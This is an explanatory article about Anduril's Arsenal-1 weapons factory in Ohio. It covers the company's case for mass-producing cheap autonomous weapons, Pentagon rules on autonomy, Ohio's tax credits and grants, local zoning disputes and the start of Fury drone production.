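# Arsenal-1: Anduril's Ohio factory for autonomous weapons

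## Why Anduril wanted a large factory: the argument up to January 2025

Arsenal-1 is a weapons factory that Anduril Industries, an American defence company, is building in Pickaway County, Ohio, next to Rickenbacker International Airport south of Columbus. Anduril announced the site in January 2025, began production there in March 2026 and finished the first aircraft, an uncrewed jet fighter called Fury, on 27 July 2026. The company plans to have 5 million square feet of factory space and make tens of thousands of drones, missiles and other military systems a year, but most of that capacity does not exist yet.

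Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus virtual-reality headset, founded Anduril in 2017 with Trae Stephens and several others. Anduril prefers to develop a product with its own money and then sell it, whereas a traditional contractor usually develops a weapon under a government contract that repays its costs and adds a fee. Anduril therefore carries more of the loss if nobody buys. Fortune (2024) put the privately owned company's valuation at $14 billion in August 2024, up from $8.5 billion in 2022. According to Arena Magazine, Anduril more than doubled its revenue in 2025, to $2.2 billion, and raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $61 billion.

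Anduril pitched the factory to investors as well as to the Pentagon. When it raised $1.5 billion at the August 2024 valuation, it said it would spend part of the money on a factory. Stephens told Fortune that the company already had enough cash to last until the end of 2025. It raised more to prepare for making fighter jets and to build relationships ahead of an eventual stock market listing.

Anduril set out its reasons in a manifesto, *Rebuild the Arsenal* (2024). That December, its chief strategy officer, Christian Brose, repeated the text almost word for word to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, 2024). The company calls its aim "hyperscale" manufacturing, which Brose told reporters means "the ability to produce tens of thousands of a given system" (Defense News, *Anduril to open software-based manufacturing hub to scale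 production*, 2024). The manifesto sets a looser target of tens of thousands of systems a year across all types. A plant that made 3,000 each of ten products a year would meet the manifesto's target but not Brose's definition.

### Small stocks, slowly replaced

Anduril's argument began with a shortage of munitions. The company wrote that the United States would use up its most important munitions in less than a week of war with China, and that Ukraine had fired a decade's worth of American-made tactical weapons in its first months of fighting Russia. Anduril did not invent the shortage. Reports from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and a war game that another think tank ran for the House committee support both claims, although war game results depend on what the designers assume about rates of fire.

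Anduril offers weaker evidence for small factories than for small stocks. The company lists what the Pentagon planned to buy in its 2024 budget: 118 long-range anti-ship missiles, 34 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and 39 Standard Missile 3 interceptors. The government's decision to buy few missiles doesn't show that manufacturers couldn't make more. Anduril says the capacity to make more does not exist, but gives no source.

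Its example of the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, is better. After Ukraine had drained the American inventory, estimates put new missiles two to three years away, and the manufacturer, Raytheon, had to bring workers out of retirement. Even here, a lack of orders was partly responsible. Raytheon said in 2022 that the Pentagon had not bought a Stinger for about eighteen years, and a production line with no customer for that long will lose its workers whatever the missile's design.

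This first step would be weaker if an established missile maker multiplied its output within a year or two of getting the money. If that happened often, the shortage would be a budget problem that the country could fix without a new kind of factory.

### Weapons that ordinary workers can build

Anduril attributes the slow replacement of weapons to their design. During the Second World War, Ford could build B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant because bombers then had a lot in common with commercial products. No car plant could build today's B-21, because modern weapons need rare materials, specialist labour and custom suppliers. The company blames the incentives of both the military and its contractors. The military buys new designs so rarely that it tries to fit every possible requirement into each one, while contractors on cost-plus contracts can pass the extra expense to the government.

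As evidence, Anduril compares Tesla's cars with the JASSM-ER, an air-launched cruise missile. One Tesla factory makes four to five thousand cars a week at about $37,000 each, while the missile's full production rate was 525 a year at $1.35 million each. The car factory therefore makes roughly 400 to 500 times as many units, at about a thirty-sixth of the price. In this case, the 525 does seem to have been a real production ceiling. But Tesla sells to millions of people, and high volume is a large part of why its cars are cheaper, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from simple design and how much from a huge market.

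The manifesto also includes the example of Bank of America analysts who mocked the idea of Tesla selling 321,000 cars in 2020, a year in which it made about 500,000. This is a good reason to distrust confident analysts, but it is little evidence about missiles.

The remedy has two parts. The first is to use components and processes that commercial industry already has. For the Enterprise Test Vehicle, an experimental missile for the Air Force, Anduril replaced a cast metal fuel tank with one made by a process used for large toys, and pressed the airframe the way manufacturers press fibreglass bathtubs. In principle, any company that makes bathtubs could then become a supplier. Anduril says that nearly 90 percent of its products can be made from commercially available components and materials, but gives no breakdown. Because the figure is the share of products that could be made this way,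 it doesn't show how many parts in a given missile still come from a single specialist, and one such part is enough to hold up a delivery.

The second part is to design weapons that people without rare skills can build. Brose's example was Fury, which has a carbon-fibre airframe, a commercial engine and simplified landing gear. Workers join the pieces with mechanical fasteners instead of complex bonding, and he compared the assembly to putting together furniture from a shop. Matt Grimm, Anduril's chief operating officer, later told ARY News' *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* that the company had picked a business-jet engine because the suppliers and maintenance network already existed. Brose was still making the labour argument in June 2026, when he contrasted Rosie the Riveter with a master welder who needs 14 years to learn the trade. He said in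 Military Times' *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (2026) that the approach lets production grow ten- or twentyfold.

The claim about labour can be tested. It would be doubtful if the plant hired mostly experienced aerospace workers, or if new workers needed many months to become useful. A simple design can also become complex. If testing shows that it can't survive jamming or rough handling, the military will add back requirements that call for specialist parts. Brose himself told Congress that the United States still needs its complex weapons and that cheap ones would supplement them.

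### One building for every product

The argument so far supports simple weapons, which a company could build in several ordinary factories. Anduril wanted one enormous building so that managers could shift people and machines towards whatever the military suddenly needed. To make that possible, it wanted to use a common set of commercial tools and machines for everything it makes. If a product needed a special tool, engineers were supposed to redesign the product rather than change the factory. Software called Arsenal OS would connect design, planning, purchasing and final assembly, so that a technician moving from one product to another would find the same screens and roughly the same way of working.

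Consolidation has a political disadvantage, which Brose acknowledged in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril Unveils Plans for Huge ‘Arsenal’ Factory to Build Autonomous Weapons*. Defence companies traditionally spread their work across many congressional districts, which gives many members of Congress a reason to protect a programme. He judged that the manufacturing gains outweighed this disadvantage.

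This step has the least evidence behind it. Anduril pointed to its existing plants as proof that its methods worked, but those plants were specialised: rocket motors in Mississippi, undersea vehicles in Rhode Island, small air-launched drones in Georgia. None showed that a workforce could switch between building a jet and a missile. If each product at Arsenal-1 ends up with its own line, fixtures and trained crew, the plant might still be sensible to build, but it would be several factories under one roof, without the flexibility to switch between products.

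The job and investment figures also changed before construction started. In December 2024 Brose promised more than 1,500 workers and an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Six weeks later Anduril (2025) announced more than 4,000 jobs and an investment of nearly $1 billion, for the same floor area and the same output of tens of thousands of systems a year.

### Who would place the orders

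Even if all of this works, Anduril can't sell missiles that nobody has ordered, and it can't finish missiles without engines, seekers and warheads. If the Pentagon orders only 500 missiles, or a supplier can deliver only 500 engines, a factory with room to build 5,000 can still add only 500 to the stockpile.

Competitors, who have an interest in doubting Anduril, were sceptical of its promises from the start, Axios (2024) reported. People who want cheap weapons to succeed also worry about orders. RealClearWire's December essay *Building the Arsenal of Freedom Can No Longer Wait* (2025) estimated that cheap weapons received at most 10% of munitions spending, with the rest going to complex ones, and called for raising their share to 30% or even half. It argued that companies needed to see the demand written into budgets, rather than "small pockets of stray cash".

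Anduril's plan leaves a gap for suppliers to fill. Arsenal-1's promised output excludes "energetics" (explosives and propellants) because they need separate handling. A missile can leave the factory complete except for its explosives, which someone else has to make in matching quantities.

Anduril gives a partial answer in its texts. Using commercial parts widens the pool of suppliers. A flexible building doesn't depend on any single programme, so if orders for one drone stop, the workers can build another. The company would build first with its own money, expecting governments to invest alongside it later. At the end of the manifesto, Anduril writes that the biggest challenge "is neither technical nor material" but whether government leaders can imagine a large increase in production and commit to it.

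That last point comes close to conceding the objection. Flexibility helps when the total amount of work is steady and only the mix changes, but not when the total is too small. Private funding does change who takes the first risk, because Anduril's investors would pay for much of the empty floor while they waited for Pentagon orders. This differs from normal defence practice, and it may well persuade some officials to buy, since nobody can object that the capacity isn't there. But the factory was still a bet on orders, most of which did not exist in January 2025.

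### Fury, Barracuda and Roadrunner

Anduril said in its January 2025 announcement that Arsenal-1 would eventually make most of its autonomous weapons, sensors and systems. The first three products announced for the plant were Fury, Barracuda and Roadrunner, which are physically very different.

Fury is a jet about 20 feet long, less than half the length of an F-16, with no cockpit. It is Anduril's entry in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, under which the US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters. The prototype is called the YFQ-44A and the production version the FQ-44A. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, set a target price for such aircraft of a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35, or tens of millions of dollars each.

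Barracuda is a family of jet-powered cruise missiles in three sizes, the Barracuda-100, 250 and 500. All three were flying by September 2024, according to Newser's *Startup Says Its New Missiles Are Cheap, Quick to Make*. Anduril says the Barracuda-500 has a range of more than 500 nautical miles and a payload of at least 100 pounds. Taiwan's state weapons developer, which plans to build it locally, gave a target price of about $216,000 in 2025. That is less than a sixth of the JASSM-ER price in Anduril's manifesto, but the JASSM-ER carries a warhead of about 1,000 pounds, so the Barracuda costs more per pound of warhead. It makes sense when 100 pounds is enough to destroy the target and a commander would rather have six missiles than one.

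Roadrunner is a drone roughly five feet tall that takes off and lands vertically on two small jet engines. The armed version intercepts other drones and aircraft by flying into them and exploding. If the operator calls off the attack, it can fly back and land for reuse, which an ordinary interceptor missile can't do. When Anduril unveiled Roadrunner in December 2023, it put the price in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

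Lattice, Anduril's software for combining sensor data and coordinating uncrewed systems, connects the products. The company argues that Lattice also makes the hardware cheaper. In air defence, for example, software that merges many readings lets an army use many cheap sensors where it once needed a few excellent ones. The argument applies less fully to Fury, because the Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that carries out its tactical tasks.

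### What the machine does and what a person decides

In all three products, "autonomous" means first of all that nobody steers. A person gives Fury a task, and software flies it, holding position near a crewed jet, avoiding other aircraft and pointing sensors. A Barracuda finds its own way to the target. A Roadrunner tracks a moving drone and closes on it faster than a person with a joystick could. Anduril's chief executive presents the technology as help for human decisions. *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025) discusses AI as a way to sort through more information than commanders can read.

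Air Force officials have said that a person will authorise the use of weapons by the service's combat drones. This is a policy, not something guaranteed by the aircraft's construction, and a software change could allow the drones to fire without that authorisation.

The policy behind such statements is Directive 3000.09, whose most recent confirmed version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't give "appropriate" a fixed meaning. It doesn't require a human to approve every attack, although many people believe it does. The directive mainly distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An autonomous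 weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

The Pentagon permits autonomous weapons, but most of them need two rounds of senior approval. The under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. The under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before the military uses it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement when there is an urgent military need.

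Anduril's products would fall on different sides of these lines depending on how the military uses them:

- A Fury that fires only at targets a pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous, and needs no senior review. If new software let the same jet choose its own targets, it would need both reviews.
- A Barracuda sent against one particular ship is also semi-autonomous. A Barracuda sent to look for any ship of a certain type is not, because the department says that a general class of targets doesn't count as a specific group.
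- Roadrunner has the most freedom. The department exempts weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they aim at objects and that an operator supervises and can stop them. Under that exemption a Roadrunner could select and destroy incoming drones by itself without any senior review.

These rules are now being revised. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use. Anduril could therefore not keep its own restriction on when a Fury may fire, even if it wanted to.

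A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed update could shorten testing and reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The deadline was 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

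## Choosing Ohio and agreeing the subsidies: January to July 2025

Anduril spent a year looking at about 400 sites in the lower 48 states, then cut the list to Ohio, Arizona and Texas, according to Axios' *Anduril promises major job growth for state tax breaks*. JobsOhio is a private nonprofit corporation that recruits companies for the state. Its chief executive, J.P. Nauseef, said in WYSU's *Defense contractor to pursue huge military tech project in Ohio* (2025) that it learned of the search in the summer of 2024. Anduril told Ohio in December that it had chosen Pickaway County, and the governor announced the project on 16 January 2025.

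### Why Rickenbacker won

Anduril wanted skilled workers, access to its customers, a runway that could take military aircraft, and room to expand, according to JobsOhio's *Anduril Chooses Ohio to “Rebuild the Arsenal” for National Security Needs*. Rickenbacker is a joint civil and military airport with two 12,000-foot runways, and it handles heavy air freight. Anduril would get a private 75-acre apron, the paved area where aircraft park and load. The company could test aircraft at the airport and fly finished products out. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, home of the Air Force Research Laboratory, is also in Ohio.

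The site also suited Anduril, which wanted to move quickly. Zach Mears, its senior vice president of strategy, said in Newman (2025), *Anduril’s Zack Mears Details Vision for Arsenal-1 Facility*, that nearly a million people lived within about an hour's drive. Anduril could also start making Fury in an existing building nearby before it had finished a new factory.

It is harder to judge how much the subsidies mattered. WOSU's *Defense contractor Anduril building in Ohio to benefit from 30-year tax credit* (2025) reported that Grant Whipple of JobsOhio told the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, the five-member board that awards the state's job credits, that several rival states had offered potentially free land. The board may grant a credit only if it finds that the credit is a major factor in the company's decision. But Whipple worked for the organisation trying to win the deal, and Anduril had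 picked Ohio a month before the board voted. On the other hand, Anduril had made its choice conditional on state and local approval of the incentives, and Arizona and Texas also have long runways and aerospace workers. Ohio probably had to offer some subsidy, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it had to offer this much.

### What Anduril promised

The Ohio governor's office, in *Ohio Partners with Anduril to “Rebuild the Arsenal”*, announced a factory of 5 million square feet on 500 acres, with the first products in July 2026. Anduril agreed to do three things by the end of 2035:

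- create 4,008 full-time jobs
- add more than $530 million in annual payroll
- invest at least $910.5 million.

It must then maintain those commitments for the remaining 20 years of a 30-year agreement, according to JobsOhio (2025).

Anduril's published commitments to Ohio don't specify how many weapons it will make, so the company could meet them all and still make far fewer than it announced. Anduril had said in its announcement that it would make tens of thousands of systems a year. Two weeks later, Axios reported that the company expected to make dozens in the first few years and eventually thousands.

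JobsOhio expects an average salary of $132,305 in 2035, which across 4,008 workers gives the payroll target of $530.3 million. That salary is high for a plant that is supposed to run on people without rare skills, though the average includes software developers and engineers and may also include a decade of pay rises. If Anduril hires mostly technicians on ordinary factory wages, it could reach 4,008 jobs and still miss the payroll target.

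Anduril committed to invest $910,492,000. Most reports of a $900 million or $1 billion investment refer to this commitment, which the governor's office called "over $900 million" and Anduril called "nearly $1 billion". Reporters often shortened Anduril's phrase to $1 billion. The exception is a February 2025 release in which the governor's office forecast an initial investment of "more than $1 billion", but the agreement JobsOhio signed in July kept the lower figure.

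The forecasts of indirect jobs seem to contain a mistake. The state predicted 4,500 indirect and induced jobs by 2035, meaning jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending. Anduril predicted "an additional 8,500 jobs" from suppliers, construction and other sectors, and Columbus Region, a local economic development website, repeated the number. But 4,000 direct jobs plus 4,500 others makes 8,500, and the Washington Examiner's *Defense contractor announces largest job creation in Ohio history* reported 8,500 as the total of direct and indirect jobs. Somebody probably mistook the state's total for additional jobs. By April Mears was predicting only 3,000 to 3,500 indirect jobs, and Anduril has no obligation to produce any of them.

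### The tax credit

On 27 January 2025 the Tax Credit Authority approved a Job Creation Tax Credit of 2.594 percent from 2026 to 2055. The governor's office estimated its value at $452,263,789 in *Governor DeWine Announces New Projects Set to Create More Than $1 Billion* (2025). The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax Anduril owes, the state pays the company the difference.

The Ohio Revised Code's *Grants to foster job creation* (2023) sets the formula for the credit. Each year the state takes the project's Ohio payroll, subtracts a baseline, and multiplies the rest by the agreed percentage. The baseline is the payroll from the year before approval, adjusted upwards for pay growth. Anduril had no jobs at the project before approval, so its baseline should be about zero. At full payroll, the credit would be 2.594 percent of $530.3 million, or about $13.8 million a year.

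Thirty years of that comes to $413 million, which is $39 million less than the state's estimate, and it assumes that all 4,008 people start work in the first year. The pay adjustment in the formula can't explain the difference. Under the Ohio Administrative Code it raises the baseline, which makes the credit smaller. Rising wages can explain it:

| Assumption | Credit over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Full payroll from 2026, no pay rises | $413 million |
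| Payroll grows evenly to $530 million in 2035, then stays flat | $351 million |
| Payroll grows evenly to $530 million in 2035, then rises 3% a year | $456 million |
| State's estimate | $452 million |

The close match in the third row shows that ordinary pay rises are enough to produce the state's estimate. Officials may have calculated it differently, because the state gave no assumptions with it.

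Most companies can get this credit for up to 15 years, but Ohio allows 30 for the operator of a "megaproject", which must either invest $1 billion or create $75 million in payroll, with both thresholds adjusted for inflation. Anduril's investment commitment is too small, so it presumably qualifies through payroll. About 570 workers on the promised average salary would meet the original $75 million threshold, so the plant could fall far short of 4,008 jobs and still count as a megaproject.

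The credit shrinks automatically if the jobs don't appear, which is a big advantage for the state. Arsenal-1 had about 140 workers in July 2026, according to WYSU (2026). At the promised average salary, Anduril would receive less than $500,000 a year in credits for a workforce of that size.

### The grant and the infrastructure money

JobsOhio announced on 9 July 2025 that it had signed a $310 million grant, payable over ten years. The Associated Press' *Ohio awards $310 million to US defense contractor* (2025) reported that Anduril must meet its commitments within ten years to receive the money. Nauseef had told Axios in January that the money goes out at specific milestones "so we don't overexpose ourselves upfront". Both accounts are consistent with a series of payments, each with its own target, though the Associated Press' could also mean a single payment at the end.

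JobsOhio did not include the targets in its announcement, though they affect how much risk it carries. If the early payments depend on jobs, JobsOhio is fairly safe. If they depend on construction spending, it could pay out much of the $310 million while the workforce is still small, and would have to recover money from Anduril if the jobs never came.

The state's third contribution pays for infrastructure. The project's request was for $70 million from the All Ohio Future Fund, which prepares large sites for development. In February the state's Controlling Board approved $86 million for the Pickaway County Port Authority, a public body. Only $70 million of this was for Arsenal-1, according to the governor's office in *Governor DeWine Announces Five New All Ohio Future Fund Sites* (2025). The other $16 million was for a sewer line to a separate 286-acre site.

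The $86 million covers part of a $123 million plan for water, sewers, gas, electricity, roads, environmental clean-up and a new taxiway, according to The Ironton Tribune's *State investing more than $92M through All Ohio Future Fund* (2025). The award is part grant and part loan, and the state can forgive the loan if the project meets conditions, including median wages at least 25 percent above the local median. Counting the whole $70 million as a payment to Anduril would overstate the company's benefit, because the taxiway will be public and other businesses can use the roads and utilities.

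The state's announcements don't list any relief from local property tax, so the calculations that follow leave it out.

### What Ohio pays for each job

The grant and the estimated tax credit add up to about $762 million, or $190,000 for each promised job. Including the $70 million for infrastructure raises the total to $832 million, or about $208,000 a job.

These numbers make the subsidies look more expensive than they are, because a job that lasts 20 years is worth more than one that lasts two. If Anduril hires evenly until 2035 and then keeps everyone until 2055, the grant and credit cost about $7,500 per job per year. In the table's 3 percent case, more than four-fifths of the credit also comes after 2035, and a dollar paid in 2050 costs the state less than a dollar paid today.

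Officials often compare the deal with Intel's chip factory outside Columbus, which received about $2 billion in incentives. Ohio is paying less per job for Anduril, because Intel promised fewer direct jobs and its incentives came to roughly half a million dollars or more for each one. Relative to investment, however, Anduril's package is much larger. Intel was building a $20 billion plant, according to the Associated Press' *Palmer Luckey’s defense company, which thrived during Trump’s first term* (2025), so its incentives equalled about a tenth of its investment. Anduril's full package equals about 91 percent of the investment it promised. Intel's delays since then are also a reason not to treat its deal as a standard of good value.

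Whether Ohio comes out ahead depends mainly on tax revenue. The governor's office projected roughly $800 million, but did not make clear over how many years or whether that included local governments' taxes. If the state expects that much by 2035, it would be well ahead by then, because most of the tax credit would still be unpaid. If $800 million is the total for 30 years, the package would use up all of it. Either way, the revenue is a gain only to the extent that the workers would otherwise have earned less or lived elsewhere. Nauseef called JobsOhio's estimate of a net benefit "very conservative", but nobody independent of the deal seems to have published an analysis of the whole package.

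### Getting the money back

Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, answered doubts about the deal by pointing out that Ohio had clawed back incentives before, including from General Motors. A state spokesman said all the tax credit money was subject to clawback, as Zuckerman (2025) reported in *Weapons manufacturer secures $452 million tax credit for 4,000-job plant near Columbus*.

The law gives Ohio's Tax Credit Authority discretion over how much of the credits to recover. Anduril must keep operating at the site for three years after the credit ends, until 2058. If it leaves during the credit's term, the authority may demand up to 100 percent of the credits back. If it leaves in the three years afterwards, the maximum is 75 percent. If Anduril stays but misses its job, payroll or investment targets, the authority decides how much to recover, if anything, and must take market conditions into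 account. Anduril would therefore have a decent case for leniency if it built only half the factory because the Pentagon bought few drones.

The board used its powers in October 2024, when it ended an agreement with a company called Sid Tool, with clawback, because the company had failed to maintain operations, according to the Ohio Tax Credit Authority's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). Nauseef also said that 98 percent of JobsOhio's deals meet their commitments and that JobsOhio would take legal action against companies that missed their benchmarks. The 98 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts deals regardless of size, and the success of many small projects wouldn't make up for the failure of one as large as Arsenal-1. Most deals are much smaller. On the day the board approved Anduril's credit, it also approved one worth $1.9 million for a BJ's Wholesale Club warehouse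 in the same county.

Critics also object to the secrecy. In January the governor's office said that JobsOhio would disclose the size of its grant only after signing, so the Tax Credit Authority and the Controlling Board approved their parts of the package months before the public learned about the $310 million. The financial information that Anduril submits for its tax credit is also confidential. But the operator of a megaproject must file a yearly report listing the number of employees at the site, the counties where they live, construction activity and the largest Ohio suppliers, and the state publishes it. Once those reports begin, the public can check the job numbers without relying on Anduril's press releases.

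### Opposition around the site

DroneXL (2025) reported that more than two dozen people protested outside the Air National Guard base at Rickenbacker in February 2025. The opposition later organised as No Ohio Anduril Plant, a coalition of environmentalists, anti-war and pro-Palestinian activists, Indigenous scholars and local residents. Some members object to any weapons factory, or to Anduril's ties to the Israeli and Emirati arms industries. Promises about milestones do not address their objections, since a plant that met every milestone would make more of the weapons they oppose. At a township zoning meeting in November 2025, a Pickaway County resident warned that the factory could become a target in a future war, according to Columbus Free Press' *Ohio with a target on it*.

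The environmental objections concern the initial plans, which involved clearing 76 acres of trees and affected 5.6 acres of wetlands, according to Matter News' *Inside the diverse coalition united against Anduril*. Anduril said it would pay for wetland and stream restoration elsewhere. Ohio's environmental agency held no public hearing, saying it had received few requests for one. An Ohio Archaeological Council official called the developer's survey cursory and said a 1914 map recorded a Native American mound on the site. The developer, CT Realty, replied that it had searched thoroughly and followed state law.

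The fight over zoning in Madison Township, which has 1,461 residents, began before anyone there had heard of Anduril. CT Realty bought the land for warehouses, and county officials later used the codename "Project Thor" to keep the weapons project secret. Ross Larue, a former member of the township's zoning board whose family has farmed there for two centuries, says he objects to the process, in which zoning is granted before residents are told what will be built.

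Larue tried twice to put rezonings to a popular vote, as Barnes recounts in *In Ohio, who really gets a say in Anduril weapons factories?*. Local officials blocked his 2022 petition after a protest from the developer and a dispute over a map. In 2025 he and another farmer, Paul Loar, petitioned against the rezoning of 178 acres for warehouses and industry. That attempt ended when the county's election board disqualified dozens of signatures. The board denied that pressure from a developer had influenced it.

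On 3 April 2025 Levi Gross, a lobbyist for Anduril, emailed an aide to Brian Stewart, the area's state representative and chair of the House Finance Committee. Gross proposed a law to stop referendums on township zoning for megaprojects. He wrote that referendums on neighbouring land posed "a significant risk to the Anduril project, which must be rezoned". Six days later the House passed a budget bill that exempted such zoning from referendums. An activist obtained the emails through a public records request.

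The emails don't show that voters would have rejected the factory, and opinion nearby is mixed. One resident of the trailer park next to the plant told Barnes that she supported Anduril "because that is our defense". But Larue and Loar each came within five votes of becoming a township trustee, so a referendum could plausibly have gone either way. Ohio negotiated ways to recover its money if Anduril breaks its promises, but residents who disliked the rezoning lost the chance to overturn it in a referendum.

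In November 2025 a developer used the new exemption when applying to rezone another 170 acres for the plant. The trustees voted unanimously for Anduril's rezoning the next month, at a meeting where several people were removed for disruption, according to Scioto Post's *Madison Township Trustees Approve Rezoning for Anduril Project*. Larue sued the township officials and the developer in March 2026, arguing that irregularities invalidated the rezoning.

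## Construction and the first production line: summer 2025 to October 2026

Anduril began assembling aircraft at Arsenal-1 in the month that Larue went to court, fourteen months after announcing the project. It could start that soon partly because it used an existing building next to the airport. Brose told reporters in January 2025 that taking over the building would let Anduril make weapons there by July 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril picks Columbus for new ‘Arsenal’ factory* (2025).

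### The buildings

The developer still had to finish the "existing" building. CT Realty said in *CT To Develop 5M SF For Anduril To Manufacture Defense Tech* (2025) that it would complete a 775,000-square-foot building that year as the first phase of the campus. By July 2025 Mears was describing Anduril's work there as the conversion of an existing building, according to WOSU's *Anduril executive gives update on drone production complex* (2025). The most likely explanation is that CT Realty, which had already built 4 million square feet of logistics buildings next door, supplied the shell and Anduril turned it into a factory. Anduril rents the building, as Simpson and Reddington reported in *Anduril Industries selects central Ohio as home of first hyperscale facility* (2026).

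Anduril calls this Building 1. It has 775,000 square feet of production space and 120,000 of offices and support areas, according to Chomsky's *Anduril advances Arsenal-1 project in Ohio*. But John Malone, who runs production of Anduril's autonomous aircraft, told reporters that the production space was about 866,000 square feet, according to Cushman's *Anduril's Arsenal-1 facility aims to provide flexible capacity for defence production*. Aviation Week's *Anduril Opens Doors Of The Fury’s Future Home* (2026) gave 365,000 square feet for the whole building, which matches none of the other accounts.

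Anduril broke ground on Building 2 in the summer of 2025. It will be slightly larger than Building 1, at about 924,000 square feet. Crews were raising its walls in January 2026, and six months later it was still a shell, according to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*.

The third structure is a hangar on the airfield. Anduril applied for a permit in late 2025 and said it would use the hangar for testing and for preparing aircraft for customers (Jarrell, 2025, *Anduril plans $31M hangar at Rickenbacker International Airport*). The airport authority planned to spend $14.5 million of its own to connect the hangar to the runways.

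| Structure | Floor space (sq ft) | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | 895,000 | In use but unfinished, July 2026 |
| Building 2 | 924,000 | Shell, July 2026 |
| Airport hangar | 55,659 | Under construction, March 2026 |
| Whole campus | 5 million | Planned for 2035 |

Building 1 is therefore about 18 percent of the planned floor space, and the first two buildings together are about 36 percent. When reporters visited in March 2026, Building 1 was largely empty apart from the Fury workstations and a few cubicles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Anduril was keeping the rest for other products, and builders were already preparing space behind a wall for a separate weapons programme.

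Mears said in 2025 that the campus would have seven buildings, CT Realty said ten, and Grimm said a dozen in July 2026, all for roughly 5 million square feet. Some of these counts may include only production buildings. Jarrell (2026), in *Anduril shares update on Arsenal-1 project in Pickaway County*, reported that Anduril plans to open the buildings in what it calls a "staggered cadence", so that capacity follows demand. This protects the company from paying for empty factories, but it also means that Anduril could stop well short of 5 million square feet if too few orders come.

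### How workers build a Fury

Before Arsenal-1, Anduril had built only prototypes of Fury, on an interim line at its headquarters in Costa Mesa, California. Aviation Week pointed out that Anduril was the only likely bidder for the Air Force's order that had never put a large jet into serial production. The company hired its first 25 Ohio production workers in July 2025 and sent them to Costa Mesa to train on the prototypes. They began returning around January 2026, and a "Fury Launch Team" of about 30 started the Ohio line.

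The line has 22 workstations, each with about the same amount of work. An aircraft goes through them in this order, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*:

1. At stations 1 to 4, workers put together the structure.
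2. At stations 5 to 11, they install the hydraulics, fuel lines and avionics (the aircraft's electronics). Malone said that most quality problems come up here.
3. At stations 12 to 19, they fit the landing gear, then the wings and the engine.
4. At stations 20 to 22, they only test, checking that each system works.

The aircraft sits on a wheeled cart that Anduril designed until it has landing gear, and then workers roll it on its own wheels. The factory therefore doesn't need the overhead cranes that aircraft plants normally use to lift heavy assemblies.

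With one shift a day, an aircraft moves to the next station every five days, so it takes 110 working days to get through the line. Malone said that with three shifts it would move every 30 hours. Tripling the shifts would by itself cut the interval only to about 40 hours, so he seems to be counting on faster work as well.

Some of that speed is supposed to come from specialisation. The launch team follows each aircraft through all 22 stations, so every technician learns roughly how to build the whole aircraft. As production grows, Anduril will assign each person to one or two stations, and eventually to just one. A technician will then need to know only about two and a half days of work, which makes new people much easier to train.

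Fury has about 5,000 "line item" parts, which probably means entries on the parts list, where one entry can cover hundreds of identical bolts. Anduril says 94 percent of the components are commercially available. This figure is more useful than the manifesto's company-wide one because it describes a single aircraft. If the percentage refers to the same list, about 300 entries have to come from specialised suppliers or from Anduril itself.

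Manufacturers dread "out-of-sequence work", when a missing part forces them to skip a job and return to it later, often after other components have covered the spot. Malone said that in the early days the line has enough room to hold an aircraft until a late part arrives. That will help less once every station has a jet, so Anduril hopes to find its weak suppliers while production is slow.

### Why Anduril left out the robots

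Anduril's managers decided against automating the factory. Keith Flynn, the senior vice president of production and a former Tesla and Toyota executive, told Aviation Week that training a person is generally easier than paying for the equipment and facilities that automation needs. He tries to get products designed so that they don't need robots, and can add robots later if production volumes justify the cost.

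Drawing on his time at Tesla, Malone said the company tried to automate everything when it began making the Model 3. That threatened the whole production increase, he said, and Tesla "ended up building cars in a tent in the parking lot". He would rather build the first aircraft by hand and use the problems that arise to decide which jobs are worth automating. His candidates include painting, moving aircraft between stations and building subassemblies.

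Anduril also avoided "monuments", the industry's word for equipment too large or too firmly fixed to move. Power and other utilities hang from rails above the floor, and everything below can roll away. If Anduril had installed a huge robot to attach the wings, Malone said, changing that step would have been very hard.

This approach has allowed some quick changes. Anduril built three versions of the assembly cart, each in about eight weeks, because technicians kept suggesting improvements. When workers had trouble applying one adhesive correctly, the company began to remove it from the design. If Anduril had already bought a machine to apply the adhesive, it would have had a reason to keep it.

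In other parts of production, Anduril has accepted more handwork than it might need. Manufacturers can drill holes in components before final assembly, so that workers only have to align and fasten the parts. Flynn planned to do this for about a third of the holes in the first batch of Furys, starting with simple shapes. Other aerospace companies have suffered delays and overruns when they tried it on complicated shapes. Drilling fewer holes in advance lowers the risk that parts won't fit, but leaves more drilling for the technicians.

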